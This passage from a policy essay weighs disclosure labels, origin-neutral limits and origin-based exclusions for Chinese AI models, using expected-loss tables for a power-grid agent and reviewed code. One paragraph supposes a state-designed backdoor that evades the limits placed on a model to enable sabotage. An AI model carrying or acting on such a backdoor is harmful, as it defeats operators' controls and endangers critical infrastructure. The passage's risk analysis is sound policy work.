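The public disclosure plan that the administration has discussed is meant to discourage the use of Chinese models without imposing new restrictions, according to Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk*. A bill of materials would instead let a power company see what is inside a product before connecting it to its network. A company that has already decided to exclude Chinese models from its control systems needs to know only what the product contains, so Just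 Security's article goes too far in calling labels meaningless without public test results.

### Applying the same tiers to every model

A regulator could ignore origin and impose the same limits on every model in a given use. These limits would go further than the market-entry tests that Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes, because a model that passed those tests could still receive far more access in one company than in another.

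The power-grid agent example shows the benefits and drawbacks of such a rule. The table gives the expected losses when $5bn is at stake and the risks are the same as before.

| | Chinese model | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| No limits on the agent | $5m | $2m |
| Limits that prevent 90% of the harm | $0.5m | $0.2m |

Limits alone reduce the expected loss from $5m to $0.5m, while switching to the substitute without limits reduces it to $2m. Switching would be the better single measure only if the limits prevented less than 60% of the harm. Limits also work on American agents that misbehave by accident and on derivatives whose base model is undisclosed, and they give staff no reason to relax their checks on domestic models.

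This comparison assumes the limits work equally well against every risk, but a state could study them and design a backdoor to get round them. Suppose both models have an ordinary risk of 0.0004, and the limits prevent 90% of it. The Chinese model also has a 0.0006 risk of state sabotage, and the limits prevent only 20% of that. The expected loss is then $2.6m with the Chinese model and $0.2m with the substitute. Unless the Chinese model is worth $2.4m more, a rule that ignores origin leads to the wrong choice.

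For the reviewed code, with $100m at stake, the same assumptions produce a difference of only $48,000, so the company that saves $200,000 by using Kimi should keep using it. The limits should therefore apply to every model, and a regulator should add an exclusion based on origin only for uses in which the possible loss is enormous. The excluded countries would depend on the buyer. A French ministry that feared pressure from Washington could use the same tiers and keep American models out of its most sensitive systems too.
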